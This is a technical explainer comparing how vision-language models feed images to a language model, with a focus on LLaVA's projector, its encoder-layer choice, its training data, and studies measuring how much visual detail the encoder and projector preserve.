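# How images enter a language model: LLaVA-style projection compared with cross-attention and key-value injection

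## What does a language model need before it can use an image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text as output. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about scanned forms and charts, and find the object that a phrase describes. Builders usually join an existing language model to an existing image encoder rather than train the whole system from scratch. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice back to two early systems, Frozen and Flamingo. The parts that join the two networks are often small by comparison, but everything the language model gets from an image has to pass through them. The way a language model handles text leaves only a few places where these parts can go.

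### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

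A language model first looks up each token of its input in a table. For every token in the vocabulary, the table stores an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) whose values are learned in training. The length of that vector is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. After the lookup, the model works only with vectors of this width and some information about their order. Its layers will process any vector of the right width, even one that did not come from the table.

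Each token now has a vector called its residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. A transformer is a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B), and each layer takes this vector, computes an update and adds it back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any depth as the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Many papers call a token's vector at a given layer a hidden state. Within each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms each token's vector separately.

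Attention begins with three trained matrices, which turn the running vector of each token into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens by taking dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. These scores determine how much of each token's value flows to the token that formed the query:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

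The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for a token is the weighted average of the values. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

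A token's query affects only that token, by determining what it receives, while its key and value determine what other tokens can receive from it. The attention formula allows queries and keys to come from different sequences of different lengths, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues already relied on this, forming queries from the tokens of the translation and keys and values from the source sentence. Cross-attention to images uses mostly the same idea, with a picture in place of the source sentence.

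In a language model that generates text, a token must not use information from later tokens. The model therefore applies a causal mask, which adds $-\infty$ to the score of every later token before the softmax so that its weight becomes zero. The output for the fifth token, for example, depends only on the first five tokens.

The FFN comes next. In the original transformer it has the form

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

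so it expands the vector to a greater width, sets the negative numbers to zero and shrinks the result back to the model's width. Current models use a variant with a third matrix that acts as a gate. The same weights apply at every position, and no information passes between tokens at this stage. Tarasov and colleagues put the share of a transformer's parameters that sits in its FFNs at roughly two thirds, and they cite work arguing that FFNs help to store factual associations. Sending image vectors through the FFNs is thus a large expense, and leaving them out might also cost the model some of what it could otherwise do with the image.

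One more piece matters for images, the KV cache. Because of the causal mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software can store them instead of computing them again. At each new step the model computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token only. *BeaconKV* (2026) writes the step as follows (leaving aside the mask), where $K$ and $V$ are the stored keys and values and $\|$ means that the new entry goes on the end:

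$$o_{t+1}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{t+1}\,[K\,\|\,k_{t+1}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V\,\|\,v_{t+1}]$$

For one sequence, the key-value cache takes $2LTH_{KV}d_hb$ bytes of memory, with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens, $H_{KV}$ key-value heads of size $d_h$, and $b$ bytes per number. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of size 128, and *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) reports that its cache takes about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens. Each token therefore takes about 0.5 MiB, whether it represents a word or a piece of an image.

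### From pixels to vectors

The image encoder in most of these systems is also a transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a nearly unmodified transformer can process images if one first cuts them into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels on a side gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A trained matrix turns the raw pixels of each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds information about the patch's position before passing the vectors through its layers. The encoder has no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other. It outputs one vector per patch, which also contains information from the surrounding patches.

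CLIP ViT-L/14, a common encoder in this literature, divides an image into patches 14 pixels square and produces a vector of width 1,024 for each. An image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 vectors. That is enough for a photograph of a dog, but a printed page of fifty lines, shrunk to the same height, has fewer than seven pixels per line, so a single patch spans two lines of text. Smaller patches or larger images help, but the number of vectors rises with the square of the resolution.

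CLIP learns about images from their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder condenses its input to a single vector. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones, which number more than a billion at their batch size of 32,768. This is called contrastive training, and it requires the encoders to match captions with images but not to generate captions.

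Many later models use SigLIP instead, which has a different loss function. CLIP normalises each similarity against all the others in the batch, whereas SigLIP judges separately whether each image and text belong together. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, found that this works clearly better with batches below about 16,000 pairs, and that the advantage fades as batches grow.

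CLIP-style training favours image features that help tell one caption from another. The subject of a photograph usually helps, but the third digit of a serial number in the corner almost never does, and no part of the loss directly rewards an encoder for keeping it. The loss also compares one condensed vector per image, while a language model generally receives the patch vectors, which the loss shapes only indirectly. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) say that plain CLIP-style encoders lag in localisation and dense, patch-level features. They addressed this by adding training tasks, including writing captions for particular regions and predicting the features of hidden patches.

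### The mismatch, and three ways around it

The image encoder supplies 576 vectors of width 1,024, but the layers of a language model such as Llama 2 7B accept vectors of width 4,096. A single trained matrix is enough to convert the encoder's vectors to the required width, and the first version of LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used one. Such a matrix, or a small network in its place, is called a projector, and the vectors it produces are called visual tokens.

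The difference in meaning is harder to resolve. A direction that represents "red" in the encoder's vectors has no particular meaning in the language model's, because the two networks were trained on separate data with different objectives. Training the encoder on captions does not remove the problem. CLIP's training pushes its image and text vectors towards each other, yet they still sit in separate regions of their shared space. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews this phenomenon, for which researchers still have no agreed explanation. The vectors of a language model that has only processed text are even further from the image encoder's. The projector, new layers or the language model itself must therefore learn to translate between them.

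Builders have three main places to make the join.

- Token insertion projects the image features to the language model's width and places them in its input sequence alongside the text, as LLaVA does.
- A cross-attention bridge adds new layers to the language model, as in Flamingo, where text tokens form the queries and image features supply the keys and values.
- Key-value injection supplies image features as extra keys and values to the attention layers that the language model already has.

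| Design | Does the image occupy places in the sequence? | Does it form queries? | Does it pass through the FFNs? | Are new attention layers added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token insertion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cross-attention bridge | No | No | No | Yes |
| Key-value injection | No, only extra keys and values | No | No | No |

The names vary from paper to paper. Laurençon and colleagues, for instance, call token insertion the self-attention or fully autoregressive architecture.

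### Fidelity and grounding

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a blue banana and asks what colour the banana is, and the model answers "yellow". Information about the colour may have been lost between the pixels and the language model. That would be a failure of fidelity, which is how much of the image's detail is still available to the language model. If the information did reach the language model, it may have answered "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow in its training text. This second kind of error is a failure of grounding, which is how far the output depends on what the image shows.

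Researchers can separate the two with a probe, a small model trained to predict one quantity from the hidden states. *CueClash* (2026) explains that if such a simple model can recover the quantity, the hidden states make it available, whether or not the model being probed uses it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to altered pictures, including the blue banana. When a model answered "yellow", its hidden states encoded "blue" almost as strongly as when it answered correctly. Across 3,451 model-example pairs, the strength of the encoding hardly predicted which answers were right (an AUC of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance).

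A probe can read visual information from a model far more accurately than the model answers questions about it. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on rendered scenes with misleading vertical cues. A probe on the model read the depth order of objects correctly in 99.0% of the scenes, while the model answered correctly in 42.8%.

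Lost visual detail may still explain some errors. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines cases where Qwen models were shown altered pictures and gave the familiar count of something instead of the true one. A probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for a model with 3 billion parameters and in 62.5% for one with 7 billion. In the remaining cases, the probes found no such clear trace of the true count, and lost detail is a possible explanation.

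Correct answers are also ambiguous evidence that a model used the image. A model that calls an ordinary banana yellow may be relying on the picture or on the fact that bananas are usually yellow, and it gets the same score either way. Good tests of grounding therefore use questions whose usual answer is wrong for the image, or require the model to point to what it is describing.

### The usual tests

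Comparisons of the three designs use many of the same public tests, most of which pair images with questions and reference answers. The first five below require reading text in the image, so they depend most on fidelity. Laurençon and colleagues note that extra visual tokens per image help mainly on tests of this type, and they give DocVQA and InfographicVQA as examples. POPE and RefCOCO test grounding most directly.

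- DocVQA: questions about scanned documents such as letters, forms and reports.
- ChartQA: questions about charts, many of which call for arithmetic on the plotted values.
- InfographicVQA: questions about infographics, where the answer may depend on text, graphics and layout together.
- OCRBench: a collection of text-reading tasks, from single words to forms and handwritten formulas.
- TextVQA: questions about text that appears in everyday photographs, such as signs and labels.
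- GQA: questions about the objects in a photograph, their properties and their spatial relations.
- MME: yes-or-no questions on a range of perception and reasoning skills.
- POPE: yes-or-no questions on whether a named object is in the image, as a measure of object hallucination (naming objects that are not there).
- RefCOCO: phrases that each describe one object in a photograph, which the model must locate.

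## How does LLaVA put an image into the token stream?

LLaVA, short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, appeared in April 2023. It connects CLIP ViT-L/14 to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, through a single trained projection matrix. That October, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which keeps the same design but uses a larger projector, higher-resolution images and more varied training data. Later models that insert visual tokens still follow this outline.

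### From pixels to patch vectors

The encoder accepts square images of one fixed size, so software first resizes the photograph. The original LLaVA used 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP, the highest resolution available for that encoder, and produces 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, and LLaVA takes the patch vectors from layer 23. *Visual Instruction Tuning* compared layers 23 and 24 on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Accuracy was 90.92% with features from layer 23 and 89.96% with features from layer 24. The paper hypothesizes that the last layer concentrates on global, abstract properties of an image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail.

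CLIP's training suggests a more mechanical reason. The contrastive loss compares a single vector per image, which comes from an extra position that runs alongside the patches. In layer 24, that position attends to the patch vectors from layer 23, so the loss has some influence on what they contain. The loss does not depend on the patch vectors that layer 24 outputs, so training does not optimize them.

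The ScienceQA gap is weak evidence because it amounts to about 41 questions out of 4,241, and some of the questions can be answered without the picture. Chen, Lin and colleagues ran a better test in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). They trained a small LLaVA-style model, with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, on each of the 24 layers in turn. Layer 23 scored higher than layer 24 on TextVQA (33.7 against 30.6), OCRBench (233 against 197) and GQA (54.6 against 53.6), but lower on CVBench, which tests spatial relations and depth (44.3 against 46.7). Some middle layers did better than either. Layer 18 scored 47.3 on CVBench, and layer 17 scored 18.5 on RefCOCO, compared with 17.1 for both layers 23 and 24.

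*Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) retrained LLaVA-1.5 on five different layers and also ranked layer 23 first overall. Its results differ from those of Chen and colleagues on reading text. They found deep layers essential, but layer 18 was best on charts and text in the five-layer comparison. Layer 23 looks like a sensible default for a model that takes only one layer, but probably nothing more. *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) notes that the LLaVA family still uses a fixed late layer, and finds that this choice is often not the best. Chen and colleagues improved results on nine of ten datasets by combining shallow, middle and deep features through one linear layer.

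### The projection

The projector in the original LLaVA is one matrix multiplication, which takes the patch vectors from width 1,024 to the 4,096 of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The columns of $Z_v$ are the 256 patch vectors, $W$ is the trained matrix, and the columns of $H_v$ are the visual tokens. $W$ has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead, with GELU (a smooth relative of the function that sets negative numbers to zero) in between. Leaving out the bias terms, it computes

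$$H_v = W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 Z_v)$$

$W_1$ is the same size as the old matrix, and $W_2$ adds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, for a total of about 21 million. That is about 0.3% of the full model, which *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes as a 24-layer encoder joined to a 32-layer Vicuna-7B. The larger Vicuna has 13 billion parameters and a width of 5,120. With this model, a 576 × 1,024 array of features becomes a 576 × 5,120 array, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, and the two-layer projector needs about 31 million weights.

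This kind of projector handles each patch separately, without mixing neighbouring patches, dropping uninformative ones or changing their order, so it outputs one vector for each of the 576 it receives. The language model does all the selecting and combining later. Expanding each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 leaves enough room to keep everything the encoder supplied, although a trained projector may not preserve all of it.

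### Into the sequence

The prompt contains a placeholder at the point where the image belongs. Software converts the words around it to tokens, looks up their embeddings as usual, and then puts the visual tokens where the placeholder was. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the result, for an image that precedes the text, as

$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$$

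where the $p_i$ are visual tokens and the $e_i$ are text embeddings. A 20-token question about a 336-pixel image becomes a sequence of 596 vectors, of which 97% are image. At the 0.5 MiB per token of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the picture takes up 288 MiB of KV cache. The same picture at 224 pixels takes 128 MiB.

From this point the layers treat visual tokens and text tokens alike, and the causal mask applies to both. Patches usually enter row by row from the top left, so a patch in the first row cannot attend to one in the last. The image encoder reduces the effect of this restriction because it has already mixed information from the whole picture into each vector.

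If the image comes before the question, the question cannot influence the visual tokens. The question and answer tokens have to get the relevant information by attending back to the image, but the cached image can be reused for follow-up questions. If the question comes first, the visual tokens can attend to it. In training, *Visual Instruction Tuning* randomly put the image before or after the question in the first turn of each conversation.

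Training uses the ordinary next-token objective but scores only the answer. It maximises

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $X_{\text{instruct}}$ the user's side of the conversation and $X_a$ the assistant's side. The model never has to predict a patch. When it gives a low probability to the right answer token, the gradient runs back through the attention layers to the visual tokens, and from there to the projector. The projector therefore learns to pass on a detail only if that detail helps to predict the words of some answer in the training data. What those answers mention is thus quite important.

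### Two stages of training

LLaVA's first training stage updates only the projector and keeps the image encoder and Vicuna frozen. The training data is 595,000 image-caption pairs filtered from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. The filter counted the noun phrases in the captions, ignored phrases that occurred fewer than three times, and added captions starting from the rarest remaining phrases, with a cap of 100 captions for very common ones. Each pair became a one-turn conversation in which the user asks for a brief description and the caption is the answer. One pass through this data took under four hours on eight A100 GPUs. *Visual Instruction Tuning* compares this stage to training a visual tokenizer for the frozen language model.

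A model that has learned only from captions is a poor assistant, so the second stage trains the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, while the encoder stays frozen. Three passes over this data took about ten hours. Updating the language model may not have been necessary for conversation. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, reports that tuning only the linear projection was enough for the chat demo, though it took longer.

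Hardly any conversations about images existed to train on, so LLaVA's developers had GPT-4 write them. The version they used accepted only text, so they gave it a handful of captions for each picture, such as "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV," and a list of objects with the coordinates of the box around each one. Both came from annotations that people had already made for COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The developers told GPT-4 to write as if it were looking at the picture and to ask only questions with definite answers, and they included a few hand-written examples in the prompt. This produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of more complex reasoning, such as a question about what challenges the people in the SUV picture face.

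The method was cheap, but GPT-4 could draw only on what the annotations mentioned. One of the SUV conversations correctly calls the vehicle black because a caption gave the colour. No caption gave the number plate, so GPT-4 could not write a reliable question about it. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argues that instructions written from text in this way limit fine-grained visual understanding, and its own dataset comes from GPT-4V, which could process the images. Still, a model can pick up some details that its training does not reward. The first LLaVA could read text in pictures to some degree, although its training data rarely called for it.

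LLaVA-1.5 used the same two training stages with different data. According to the first version of Liu and colleagues' paper, the projector-only stage used 558,000 web images with captions written by BLIP, a captioning model. The second stage grew to 665,000 examples. These included the same 158,000 from GPT-4, existing datasets of questions about photographs, book covers and image regions, and 40,000 text-only conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Training took about 26 hours on the same number of GPUs.

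### What made the difference

Both papers removed or added parts one at a time. In the original LLaVA, the instruction data mattered most for conversation. A text-only GPT-4 graded LLaVA's answers to 90 questions about 30 COCO images, relative to answers from a GPT-4 given the captions and bounding boxes. The full model scored 85.1%, compared with 73.8% when trained on conversations alone and 21.5% without instruction tuning. On ScienceQA, skipping the projector-only stage cut accuracy from 90.92% to 85.81%, a far bigger loss than using the worse encoder layer. Replacing the larger Vicuna with the 7-billion-parameter version lowered accuracy by 1.08 points.

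Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 by making cumulative changes to the original LLaVA. The table gives their results on GQA, the perception part of MME (maximum score 2,000) and MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades.

| Change, added to all those above it | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7B, 224 pixels | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Short-answer questions from VQA-v2 | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
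| Prompt that specifies the answer format | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| Two-layer projector | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| Outside-knowledge and text-reading data | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| Questions about image regions | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |
| 336-pixel images | 51.4 | 1450 | 30.3 |
| GQA training data | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |
| Text-only ChatGPT conversations | 62.0 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| 13B language model | 63.3 | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

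Nearly three quarters of the MME gain at 7B came from the VQA-v2 questions and the format prompt, which reads "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Much of that gain probably has little to do with vision. The original LLaVA tended to answer yes to yes-or-no questions such as MME's, because its training data had few of them. The jump on GQA came from training on GQA's own images. The better projector added 31 points on MME and half a point on GQA, and the sharper images added 24 and about one. The gain from each change could have been different if the changes had been made in another order, but the table gives no evidence that the projector was the first LLaVA's main limitation.

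LLaVA-1.5 kept over 98% of its performance when trained on a random half of the second-stage data mixture.

### Why so small a projector works

Earlier work had suggested that a frozen language model could use projected images. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick et al., 2021) described Frozen, which encoded a whole image as just two vectors and placed them before the text. The weights of its 7-billion-parameter language model stayed fixed, but gradients passed through the model to train an image encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images. This is nearly the reverse of LLaVA, which trains the language model and keeps the image encoder frozen.

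Frozen, trained only on captions, answered 29.5% of VQA-v2 questions correctly, and 38.2% with four worked examples in the prompt. To measure how much the images helped, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a blind version on blacked-out pictures. It scored 26.2% and 33.3%, so the images added only three to five points. Fine-tuning the language model on the captions lowered accuracy to 24.0% without examples and 29.2% with four, which they attributed to having far less caption data than text data. LLaVA does fine-tune its language model, with good results, but it trains on instructions and answers that resemble users' later requests.

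Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, went further and froze both networks. They trained only a linear map from an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and compared encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. CLIP had learned from captions, an NF-ResNet from category labels, and BEiT from images alone, by predicting hidden patches. The table shows captioning scores on NoCaps (CIDEr-D, which measures agreement with human captions) and VQA-v2 accuracy with four examples in the prompt.

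| What feeds GPT-J | NoCaps captions | VQA-v2, four examples |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear map only | 43.9 | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet, linear map only | 28.5 | 39.2% |
| BEiT, linear map only | 18.9 | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet with random weights | 5.0 | 37.4% |
| CLIP, with encoder and language model also tuned | 38.7 | 41.5% |
| No image | – | 37.0% |

The linear map with CLIP did about as well as a system that also tuned the networks on either side. A linear map can rotate, stretch and combine directions but cannot carry out complicated logic, so the two networks must already organise a good deal of visual content in compatible ways. Given pictures of animals, GPT-J named the right animal in 59% of cases with CLIP and only 13% with BEiT, which was trained without language. But the wrong animals it named with BEiT were about as similar to the right ones as those it named with CLIP, so BEiT conveyed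 general appearance but mostly not names. After BEiT was fine-tuned to classify images, its captioning score rose to 45.3, above CLIP's.

These results do not show that a linear map carries over most of what an image contains. Captions need only the main content, and on VQA-v2 the CLIP version scored just 3.4 points higher than a model given no image, while the BEiT version scored lower than that model. Language models can also fill in plausible surroundings. Merullo and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a beach and mentions a sandcastle it had no evidence for. The comparison between encoders is also not fully controlled, because they supplied different numbers of vectors (144 for CLIP, 196 for BEiT and only 2 for the NF-ResNet).

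The result also doesn't mean that the projector translates patches into words, because the projected vectors still pass through all the layers of the frozen language model. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) summarises earlier work by Schwettmann and others, who used the same kind of linear map and found that neurons in deeper layers convert visual information to text. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) similarly found that visual tokens come to match the language model's text features only in its middle and later layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states down into a few active features at a time.

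Krojer and colleagues suggest an explanation for this delay. They trained projectors between frozen networks and compared the visual tokens with the hidden states of words in real sentences, taken from many layers. Visual tokens at the input resembled text states from about layers 8 to 16 more than they resembled word embeddings. So a projected patch can look unlike the text in the first layer but already be in a form that later layers use. Across 15 models, this method found a recognisable meaning for 68% of visual tokens, against 32% for comparison with the embedding table. However, *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the delay is not universal across language models.

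The same experiments give a rough idea of how well the projector works by itself. Models with CLIP or SigLIP and a trained projector averaged 6.8 on a ten-point scale for detailed captions. Those with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, averaged 4.4. Qwen2-VL-7B, which Alibaba trained much more extensively, scored 8.5.

### Later changes to the recipe

A 336-pixel image is too coarse for small print, and the encoder cannot simply take a larger one, because it learned at a fixed size. Builders can stretch its position information to cover more patches, but it then usually needs further training on a great many image-text pairs. Liu and colleagues tried tiling instead, in a variant called LLaVA-1.5-HD. It works as follows:

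1. Software picks a target size of up to six tiles, each 224 pixels square, that preserves the image's detail without wasting pixels, and then resizes and pads the image to fit.
2. CLIP encodes each tile separately, and the software reassembles the results into one large grid of features.
3. The software drops features that cover only padding, and adds a special token at the end of each row so that the language model can tell the shape of the image.
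4. It flattens the grid into a sequence and appends the features of a small version of the whole picture.

The small version matters because the encoder's attention stops at the edge of each tile. If a seam cuts a dog in half, neither tile has information about the other half. Adding the small version raised a 7B model's MME score from 1425.8 to 1497.5 and its MM-Vet score from 31.9 to 35.1. On the 13B model, tiling as a whole raised TextVQA from 61.3 to 62.5 and MM-Vet from 36.1 to 39.4, but lowered MME from 1531.3 to 1500.1.

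Liu and colleagues also argue that higher resolution reduces hallucination, because a model learns to invent details when its training answers describe details too small for it to make out. The explanation is plausible, but their POPE scores rose by only half a point or less, perhaps because POPE's questions are about whole objects and not fine details.

Tiling lengthens the token sequence. Six tiles of 256 tokens each make 1,536 visual tokens, and the overview brings the total to 1,792, not counting the row markers. In a 7B model, these tokens take up about 900 MiB of cache for a single image.

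Merging neighbouring patches brings the number of visual tokens back down. The common method joins the vectors of each 2 by 2 block end to end, and the projector maps the result to a single token. A 24 by 24 grid then gives 144 tokens instead of 576, and the six tiles give 384 instead of 1,536. Qwen2-VL merges patches this way, and InternVL 1.5 reduces each 448-pixel tile from 1,024 tokens to 256 by a similar rearrangement. With CLIP's vectors, four patches contain 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers, exactly the width of a 7B Vicuna, so merging need not discard anything at this step. But the language model then has to separate four patches that share one vector, and larger blocks would not fit in that width without compression. A resampler such as the Q-Former can reduce the count much further, since its output has a fixed length whatever the size of the image.

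The last change is to train the encoder, which LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 both keep frozen. Early evidence gave little reason to train it. When Merullo and colleagues tuned the NF-ResNet along with the linear map, the model's NoCaps score fell from 28.5 to 27.3 and its four-example VQA-v2 accuracy did not change. But those models learned from short web captions, and keeping small details in the encoder's output seldom helps to predict such captions. Later developers had far more data, including documents and charts, and many of them unfroze the encoder. LLaVA-OneVision, a 2024 successor to LLaVA, trains all three parts together after the projector-only stage, with a lower learning rate for the encoder. If a training question is about the third digit of a serial number, the gradient can then update the encoder, which is where that detail is first lost.

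## How much of the image survives the projection?

When LLaVA gives a wrong answer about a picture, the encoder or the projector may have lost the detail it needed, or the detail may have reached the language model without affecting the answer. Researchers have measured each possibility separately. In LLaVA-style models, they find the largest drop inside the language model and a fairly small one in the projector, while the evidence on the encoder is mixed.

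### Details the encoder misses

The best-known evidence against the encoder comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2 does not. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The researchers then looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

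The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 of these "CLIP-blind" pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores about 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 scored below the guessing level, and only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it.

The study also tested encoders directly, by having them match images to captions. The CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses got 20.0% of the pairs right, and the best of ten encoders got 39.3%. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two of nine kinds of detail, colour and the state of objects. Orientation, counting and viewpoint were among the seven that stayed hard. LLaVA-1.5 tended to be weak on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. This is weak evidence that CLIP causes LLaVA-1.5's weaknesses, because the correlation covers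 only nine categories and some kinds of detail may be hard for any model.

A bigger problem is that the search for CLIP-blind pairs compared one condensed vector per image, whereas LLaVA uses the 576 patch vectors. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested whether this matters. It compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which contains the same encoder with the same weights, on photographs of objects in controlled arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP matched both captions correctly in 1.9% of left-right pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%.

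CLIP's score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it gives both images in a pair almost the same vector. It would then choose the same caption for both, getting one image right and the pair wrong. This is consistent with its 49.0% accuracy on single images. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's training data did not help. Li, Koh and Du also trained two versions of LLaVA in the same way, one on only the condensed vector and the other on the patch vectors. The first had a pair accuracy of 8.7% and the second 68.9%, so the patch vectors contain left-right information that the condensed vector mostly lacks.

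On MMVP, which Li, Koh and Du converted to caption matching, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0% and CLIP 14.0%. This gap weakens the case that the encoder is at fault, but many of LLaVA-1.5's remaining failures could still begin there.

Later work has tried to improve the encoder in several ways. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP to capture more detail and raised its score on MMVP's caption-matching test. *Eyes Wide Shut?* mixed DINOv2 features into LLaVA. MMVP answers improved as the share of these features rose to about three quarters, but the model became worse at following instructions. Other developers have combined several encoders. *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 GPU-hours to retrain a model with all 31 combinations of five encoders and measure what each one adds. Training on captions may not be essential. *Scaling Language Free Visual Representation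 Learning* (2025) found that encoders trained on images alone can match CLIP-type encoders across 16 question-answering tests, given enough parameters and data.

### Changes made by the projector

LLaVA's projector is wide enough to keep everything it receives, but training does not require it to. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied two measures of how much a trained projector changes its input to LLaVA, Idefics2 (an open model whose resampler reduces 576 vectors to 64) and Qwen2.5-VL (which merges each group of four neighbouring patches).

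The first measure compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after projection. Li, Tang and colleagues averaged the vectors of each image into one, found the $k$ most similar images, and did the same with the projected vectors. The overlap ratio is

$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

where $N(x,k)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $x$. If two of three neighbours stay the same, the ratio is 0.67. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of their neighbours, and LLaVA's best result was 61.6%, with $k=100$. Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth.

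These figures measure change, which is not necessarily loss. Suppose a projector multiplied one number in every vector by ten. Many vectors would have different nearest neighbours, but dividing that number by ten would restore the originals exactly. Li, Tang and colleagues took photographs of 200 bird species and used each one to search for others of the same species. With LLaVA's vectors, the success rate within the top five results fell from 21.8% before projection to 17.2% after. With Qwen2.5-VL's it rose from 11.7% to 26.4%, although projection had changed that model's nearest neighbours the most. Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained its encoder together with the rest of the model, so the projector may have learned to complete processing that the encoder leaves unfinished.

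The second measure is a more direct test of loss. Li, Tang and colleagues trained a separate network $f_\theta$ to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the projector's output, and measured the error at each patch $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\left\|\psi(x)_i-f_\theta(C(\psi(x)))_i\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the encoder's output for image $x$, and $C$ is the projector. The average error on COCO photographs was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The features were normalised, so a network that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1. The network for LLaVA therefore recovered roughly nine tenths of the variation in the encoder's features.

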